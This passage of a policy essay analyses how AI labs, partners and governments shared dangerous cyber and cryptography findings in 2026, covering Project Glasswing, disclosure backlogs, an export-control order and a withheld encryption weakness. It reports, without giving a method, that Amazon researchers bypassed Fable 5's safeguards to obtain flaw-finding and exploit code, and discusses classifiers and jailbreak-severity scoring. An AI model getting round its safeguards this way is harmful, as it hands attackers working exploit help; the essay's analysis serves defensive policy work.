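In an earlier trial, Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method on GPT-2, an old model, with biology questions. The evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), but both the model and the questions were public. Trask and colleagues instead used a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and questions no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the questions and judged the answers.

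The secrecy was only partial. Some of the model's software was Google's own code. AVERI could not inspect this code or limit it to approved functions, but agreed to go ahead. Google also ran the cloud service and the system that verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing to some extent. The model fitted on one processor, whereas the largest models need many linked machines.

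Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review took the most time, and the two sides could finish those before an emergency. But such a test can only show that a model is dangerous. It doesn't let anyone use the model, which is what defenders wanted to do in April 2026.

### What Anthropic offered

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and some might not be careful.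 The company withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

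Anthropic gave Google, Amazon and Microsoft access to its best model before the public, although all three develop competing models. It probably lost little by this, because prompting a model shows a partner what it can do but not how to build it. Anthropic's customers also depend on Windows and Chrome, so they benefit if Microsoft and Google use the model to make those products more secure.

Most of the trouble over secrecy came from the partners. They had promised to share information with each other as far as they could, but their agreements with Anthropic contained confidentiality clauses. Anthropic said that partners had asked for these protections before handling sensitive findings, and that they feared becoming targets for attackers (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that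 no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*).

In mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic told partners that they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools and code. They could share these with other companies' security teams, regulators, software maintainers, the press or the public if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, soon published an account of its experience and invited other teams to compare notes. Cisco released a specification for building a similar system to find flaws. The original confidentiality clauses may have made companies more willing to join, but Gottheimer was right that such clauses should never cover warnings. Anthropic could have written that exception into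 the first contracts.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the partners' software. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published the open-source results in enough detail for readers to follow them from one stage to the next.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number | Whose judgement |
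|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | The model's |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model's |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases |
| Valid | 1,587 | The same assessors' |
| Valid, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same assessors' |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Anthropic's estimate, partly from the model's ratings |
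| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | Anthropic's count, probably too low |

Of the 530 reported flaws, 175 came from unchecked reports, sent to maintainers who had asked for findings without waiting for a check. Only the model had rated the severity of those 175, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,587 valid flaws. Anthropic also applied the assessors' 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 and projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 genuine high or critical flaws. This assumes that the flaws the assessors checked first were typical of the rest.

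Repair had become the bottleneck because the model had mainly sped up finding flaws. People still had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that no fix existed and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, had to design and test a patch. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The count of 75 fixes understates progress because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and Anthropic missed some fixes released without a public notice.

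Companies moved much faster when repairing their own code, which didn't require persuading anyone outside the company to act. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model that was already on sale to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The backlog had grown by early November. Anthropic's public dashboard counts reported flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

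| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that nobody had independently checked will be false alarms. Suspected flaws were also waiting to be reported. By November, the model and its successors had produced 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

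Anthropic can't publish the details of unfixed flaws, so outsiders have trouble checking its claims. It partly addresses this with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing the text even slightly gives a different code. Anthropic posts hashes for the findings it has reported or plans to report. Attackers can't learn anything useful from the hashes. Anthropic adds the details of a finding after the disclosure period, and anyone can then check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed its account since it posted the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

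In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected to being asked to take it on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has some outside support on that point, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

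The criticism of the counts is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed 202. Anthropic's own assessors had also lowered many of the model's ratings in May, so a good share of its "critical" flaws are probably less than critical. Even half of them would still be a great deal of work for volunteers.

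### Who got in

The launch partners were nearly all American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. In late April Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the European Union to demand access, arguing that European banks couldn't realistically test their defences against an attacker who had such a model. The European Central Bank questioned the banks' risk officers about their preparations. When the euro area's finance ministers discussed the matter on May 4, no European government had access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

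Not every supervisor wanted immediate, broad access to the model. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned that such access could itself endanger the banks, because their security teams might be unable to cope with everything the model found. The open-source figures suggest this fear was reasonable.

Much of the resistance to wider access came from Washington, where the White House spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. It worried about misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group didn't exist yet. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos, and the Treasury had asked for it. The security concern had some basis, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos soon after the limited launch.

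Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, put part of the blame on Europe in an opinion article for CEPA, an American think tank. If Anthropic had offered Mythos on the European market, the EU's AI Act could have required risk assessments, testing and documentation, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Ilves also argued that Europe had no testing body that American companies and security agencies trusted, whereas Britain had AISI. The first argument is a guess about Anthropic's motives, but the second is more convincing because AISI tested the model within weeks of its announcement. A government that wants early notice of a dangerous model should probably first set up a secure place to test it.

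On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted, so outsiders couldn't tell which countries still lacked access.

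Europe's wait of about eight weeks did limited harm where the flaws were in widely used software, because a browser patch protects banks in both Frankfurt and New York. The wait mattered more for systems that only European banks or utilities run, which American partners had no reason to scan.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

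Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order didn't cover its other models.

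The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. The company argued that if a narrow bypass like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

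This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. But Anthropic also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day, but many of the foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable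 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Government control is a third barrier to sharing in an emergency, separate from commercial secrecy and hazardous information. Chinese officials used it in January 2020 to stop laboratories from publishing, and the Dutch government required an export licence for a bird flu paper. In June 2026 the owner of the information wanted to share it with vetted partners it had already chosen. The government's order overrode that choice and restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. Its terms did not bar American criminals, but they cut off a foreign engineer who had helped to build the safeguards.

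The suddenness was also a problem, because a security team can't build its defences around a tool that may disappear without warning. Glasswing partners presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, but customers who relied on Fable 5 had to switch to weaker models.

None of this means that a company should have the last word, since a government may know about threats that a developer doesn't. Anthropic itself wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. In June the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique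 would have scored very low on the first criterion.

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. In late June, after a government request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these customers as vetted partners.

### OpenAI's identity checks

Anthropic picked which organisations got access, whereas OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its existing scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, if they could prove who they were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

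OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, using the example of a security flaw that is already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the code so that they can check whether a patch works. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group with stricter checks, will try the attack on a live system.

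GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but was not much more capable. OpenAI was therefore relaxing the rules on a model that anyone could already use in some form, whereas Anthropic was limiting access to a capability the public didn't have. Admitting a large group was less risky for OpenAI, so comparing the sizes of the two schemes directly is unfair to Anthropic.

In August OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme for defenders and gave it two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that often block legitimate security work, and Daybreak Red adds models specially trained in hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack.

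| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue helps with tasks like reviewing code or investigating a break-in, but Red provides nearly all the dangerous help. OpenAI controls both tiers with identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations. From September, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make a stolen password useless on its own.

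An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they will do with an attack tool. It suits capabilities that are already fairly common. OpenAI was as cautious as Anthropic with new capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that days before the August expansion, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it reached a critical level of hacking ability in testing.

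Both schemes also give AI companies influence over the security industry, which is the objection Shevlane anticipated. Security firms without access have to compete against firms that have it, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power.

### Sharing the answers instead of the model

After July, both companies looked for ways to help defenders they would not trust with direct access to their models. On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to run the model inside their products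 on the same terms. OpenAI had announced something similar eleven days earlier in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

This is the narrowest form of structured access so far, and perhaps the most useful in an emergency, because a hospital can receive a patch without proving that it is trustworthy or hiring people who know how to direct a hacking model. The arrangement depends on customers owning the code they scan, since a list of unfixed flaws in somebody else's software would help an attacker. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that patch open-source software. The fund is meant to relieve the bottleneck in patching, but credits pay for computing, and the shortage is mostly of people.

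Glasswing gave defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic had forecast. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 showed similar skills about three months later, and its safeguards were easy to remove. By then, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched.

Anthropic has released separate public and restricted versions of its models. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On October 6 it opened a three-tier verification programme to applications from security teams and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of input after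 the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the newest version.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to host such work. Anthropic itself still vets Mythos users and has been expanding Glasswing in consultation with the US government.

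## The December 2026 warning about encryption

In early December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies urged organisations to speed up the replacement of encryption that protects much of the internet. AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of it, but neither they nor the government would name the affected methods or describe an attack. Everyone learned at once what to switch to, but not which systems to switch first, and experts spent the week guessing. Withholding the details of the attack was probably right, but they will probably not stay secret until the replacement is finished.

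### Why encryption has no quick patch

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks, and helps to keep hackers out of cars and power grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Two computers that have never communicated must agree on a key, even if someone is listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the two main public-key systems, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is not. The other system uses the mathematics of elliptic curves. Both also produce digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine.

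Nobody has proved that reversing these calculations must be hard. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI doing mathematics might find an easy way to reverse them. Cryptographers already knew that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum effects, could break both RSA and elliptic curves, though nobody has yet built one large enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, has been publishing replacements since 2024. These "post-quantum" standards run on ordinary computers but use mathematics that should resist attacks by quantum ones.

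So a fix existed before the warning, but installing it is slow. When Dan Kaminsky found the flaw in the internet's address system in 2008, vendors could change a few lines of code and send out a patch. A weakness in the mathematics, by contrast, affects every product that uses that mathematics, however well the code is written. Organisations have to find all those products, and both ends of each connection must support the new method before they can drop the old one.

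The problem is worse for hardware. The NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, warned on December 2 that some devices may never be able to change the cryptography that checks their built-in software, in which case their owners would have to replace them. In older guidance, the agency estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

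Most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. But Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that post-quantum digital signatures are much less common, partly because they seemed less urgent. An attacker can copy an encrypted message today and read it years later, but can't forge a signature until they have a working attack.

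Accounts of the US government's own deadline differ. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that an executive order in June had moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, while agencies have until 2035 to finish. The second account is more detailed, and its 2030 deadline is probably the one Otto reported.

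### The attack that Anthropic published

The week began with a different discovery. On Saturday, November 28, The Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding findings that could upend internet security. Speculation grew when 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel to assess new attacks. Late on Monday, Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

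A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems, such as finding the grid point nearest a given position, are very hard to solve. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for keys and signatures, rely on that difficulty. To run faster, they use grids with extra algebraic structure, and cryptographers had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit that structure. Unreleased Claude models found a way to exploit it with a quantum computer.

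The attack matters for how its cost grows. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the number of steps, for a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, as roughly:

n^(c log n), where c is a constant

This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(n/2), but it can be much larger when n is small. Suppose, with invented constants, that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²).

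| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^512 steps | 2^2000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 steps | 2^2880 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 steps | 2^3380 steps |

In this example, the new attack outperforms the older attacks only when the blocks are many times larger than the 256 that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, and even then it is hopelessly impractical. CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions of the real standards with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and called that "galactic". The older attacks need much less computation but are still far from feasible. However, the group expected someone to improve the new attack soon, and couldn't say whether the improvements would matter at the sizes people use.

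Anthropic had sent its results to several of these cryptographers and to the US government on November 16. The public received the papers two weeks later, on the same day as an independent assessment. Its advice was that organisations should keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old systems. They should also choose the strongest version they can run, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make sure they can replace any scheme quickly. Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, told those already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was the greater risk.

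In July the company had also published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack after reading the literature and running experiments, with occasional guidance from a person who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on July 29 HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. Openness was easy to justify both times, because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody can carry out the November attack on the standards, but the December findings were about cryptography that people already relied on.

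### The discoveries that stayed secret

On December 2, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed on X that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). He added that the researchers were giving the industry time to act before any techniques became public.

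The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's papers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also moved up the migration of their own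 systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

| | The lattice attack | The secret weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affects | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some other cryptography in use |
| Told in advance | Several cryptographers and the US government | The US government first; later at least Cloudflare and Britain's cyber centre |
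| Told to the public | The full method, on November 30 | That weaknesses exist, on December 2; who found them, on December 5 |
| Public expert review | Yes, on the day of publication | None |
| Advice | Carry on with the migration | Speed up the migration |

The two companies probably made the right choice about what to publish and what to withhold. An attack requiring more than 2^1000 operations can't help anyone break into anything, and publishing it may let outside researchers find out how far it can be developed. A usable attack on current encryption would endanger everyone who had not yet migrated, and some of them could take many years to do so.

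Because of the secrecy, even the organisations that have to do the work must take the finding on trust. They can't learn whether an attack needs a quantum computer, what it would cost, or whether "not an immediate threat" means a year or ten. Ordinary software embargoes don't have this drawback. When 150 vendors received a warning in 2008, their own engineers could check whether the flaw was real.

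Withholding the dates is harder to judge. An attacker could use them to estimate how capable a model has to be to make such discoveries. Competitors would also learn how quickly the companies' unreleased models had advanced, and everyone else would learn how long the companies and the government had known before the warning. The statement gives no reason for the omission, and any of these could explain it. Otherwise, commercial secrecy seems to have mattered little, since two fierce competitors issued a joint statement about their similar discoveries.

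### What the missing details cost

Some of the week's confusion came from poor wording and timing, not from the need to keep the attack secret. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, it and the other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true, because the first addressed the owners of classified systems, whose secrets may still matter in 2050, and the second addressed the whole country. But someone running a hospital's computers would have had to read both documents closely to see that, and might still not have known which applied.

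The timing was a worse problem, because the government told everyone to hurry towards the post-quantum standards two days after news of an attack on them. Readers could easily conclude that the government was responding to Anthropic's papers, or that its advice made no sense. Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the advice and the papers were connected. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA's announcement left open whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. On December 5, the companies said plainly that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Saying so on December 2 would have told an attacker very little and avoided three days of confusion.

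NIST was the obvious body to explain. Late on December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organisations to speed up their migration. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, pointed out that this named no algorithms and seemed to answer only the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also reported that the people who knew the details were, as far as he understood, sworn to secrecy. Anyone who spoke out could lose access to information about the biggest event in their field. That left the public with informed guesses of varying quality:

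- Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
- Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of those curves, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may use the word for an attack that is still too expensive to carry out.
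- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

Valsorda's guess shows how hard it is to give useful advice without revealing the secret. The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several methods not approved for those systems, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The agency did not say that any of the unapproved methods were broken, but a list of what to remove and what may stay is a strong clue to where the weakness is. Outsiders similarly worked out the Meltdown flaw from the patches. If the guess about P-256 is right, an attacker could have made it just as easily, but some defenders may now be replacing the wrong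 systems first if it is wrong.

Soghoian's larger worry was a rushed migration, on the scale of the repairs before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. Important systems can fail during such a change, and hurrying makes it more expensive. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also reported that experts urged calm and that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though the experts still advised businesses to move quickly. The risk of a rushed migration is a good reason to tell organisations which changes can wait, but not a reason to have withheld the warning, because silence would have left everyone less time to prepare.

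The warning was also less trusted because it came from the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them and so can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use, in which case an earlier warning could have avoided the rush. No public evidence shows that it had. He said the US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but thought it favoured secrecy and probably didn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It would be better for an official body that doesn't break codes, such as NIST, to announce the next warning, provided it is told enough to answer questions.

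### Whether to pause the research

AI companies could limit the danger by pausing their work on breaking encryption, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Each new attack is another secret to protect, and defenders are already struggling to replace the encryption they use now. If fewer researchers worked on attacks, there would also be fewer people who could leak a finding or have it stolen.

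Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser wanted findings disclosed with care, but held that cryptography becomes stronger when people try to break it. Users trust a system because skilled attackers have tried for years and failed. If American companies stopped trying, a weak system would look as trustworthy as a strong one until an adversary attacked it. Goldwasser also argued that no one could assume such discoveries would stay in one country or a few laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser did not think the recent findings showed that current encryption was failing, but did think they made it more important to have defences that people can change quickly.

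Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement but did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They have an interest in continuing, since a pause might delay tests they run before releasing a model. But Goldwasser's argument doesn't depend on their motives, and July's results support it. Selected outsiders already had access to Mythos Preview when it broke HAWK, and the person operating it was not a specialist.

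The argument is weaker against a narrower limit, such as keeping the work within a small team, which would let testing continue while fewer people learned how to carry out an attack. But academic cryptographers would then learn less about which systems had survived. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. For post-quantum candidates, this would help NIST choose good standards at little risk. For older systems it could be hazardous, because anyone could see which ones were missing from the list of survivors. A sensible division would be to publish work on the new standards and give a small, mixed group of outside cryptographers access to the rest. The companies' new safeguards could hinder even the work on new standards if they block legitimate researchers from testing them.

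### How long the secret can last

Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which weakens the case for secrecy. They did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find it too. If they found different ones, there may be more to discover, and keeping these two secret protects less than it seems to.

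The evidence is limited because the companies train similar models on much of the same mathematics, so their discoveries were not fully independent. Their models were also unreleased, and most other developers may still be well behind. But everyone now knows there is something to find, and several well-known experts have suggested where to look, so an attacker has less reason to spend a year on the wrong algorithm.

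Under the embargo formula for software flaws, even a modest rate of rediscovery makes a method unlikely to stay secret for years. Suppose nobody leaks the method and outsiders would rediscover it once a year on average. The secret would have about a 56% chance of lasting until the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their systems. It would have less than a 2% chance of lasting until the end of 2030, and the US government allows some of its systems until 2035 to move. The rate is invented, but even at a third of that rate, the chance of the secret lasting until the end of 2030 would be only about one in four.

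Secrecy therefore most helps organisations that can migrate in the next year or so. It helps owners of power-grid equipment or old medical devices much less, because they may need the rest of the decade, and it does nothing for messages that someone has already copied. Those messages are protected only while the attack stays expensive to carry out. The day before the warning, Prince told Fortune that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure, and that the week's scare was only the start (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). If he is right, systems that can swap one algorithm for another will be more valuable than any particular replacement algorithm.

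The companies' schedules may be the most informative part of the disclosure, because a company is unlikely to bring forward an expensive migration by several years for a remote danger. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter of December 7, lists further changes. Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, use these keys to sign certificates. The Chrome change is consistent with the guesses about P-256 but doesn't prove them.

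### What defenders outside the United States could do

A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya could act on the warning the same day as an American company, because NIST's standards are public and anyone may use them. The most useful first step is fairly easy: website operators can turn on a hybrid method that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Chrome and Mozilla recommend it. Organisations can also list where they use public-key cryptography, start with data that must stay secret for decades, and refuse to buy equipment that can't change its algorithms.

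Large American companies will do some of the work for other countries. A browser update or a change at Cloudflare protects users in many countries. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites worldwide, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February 2027. Because these changes apply across borders, foreign website owners will also have to meet Chrome's March deadline, whether or not anyone briefed their government.

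Richard Horne, who heads Britain's cyber centre, told organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up their migration. He told most others to improve their general security and take a measured approach to migrating. Because Britain had been briefed, he could reassure most users with more authority than an official who had only read the press release. Other governments had to decide how far to trust the NSA, or rely on the British confirmation.

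Defenders that use their own national encryption face the largest information gap. China's SM2 standard, for example, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve that differs from P-256. SM2 may share the weakness if the discovery applies to elliptic curves in general, but it may be safe if the discovery exploits something particular to P-256. A government could switch to NIST's standards in either case, but one that distrusts American standards would have to judge its own without knowing what the Americans had found.

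## AI accidents inside companies and the duty to report them

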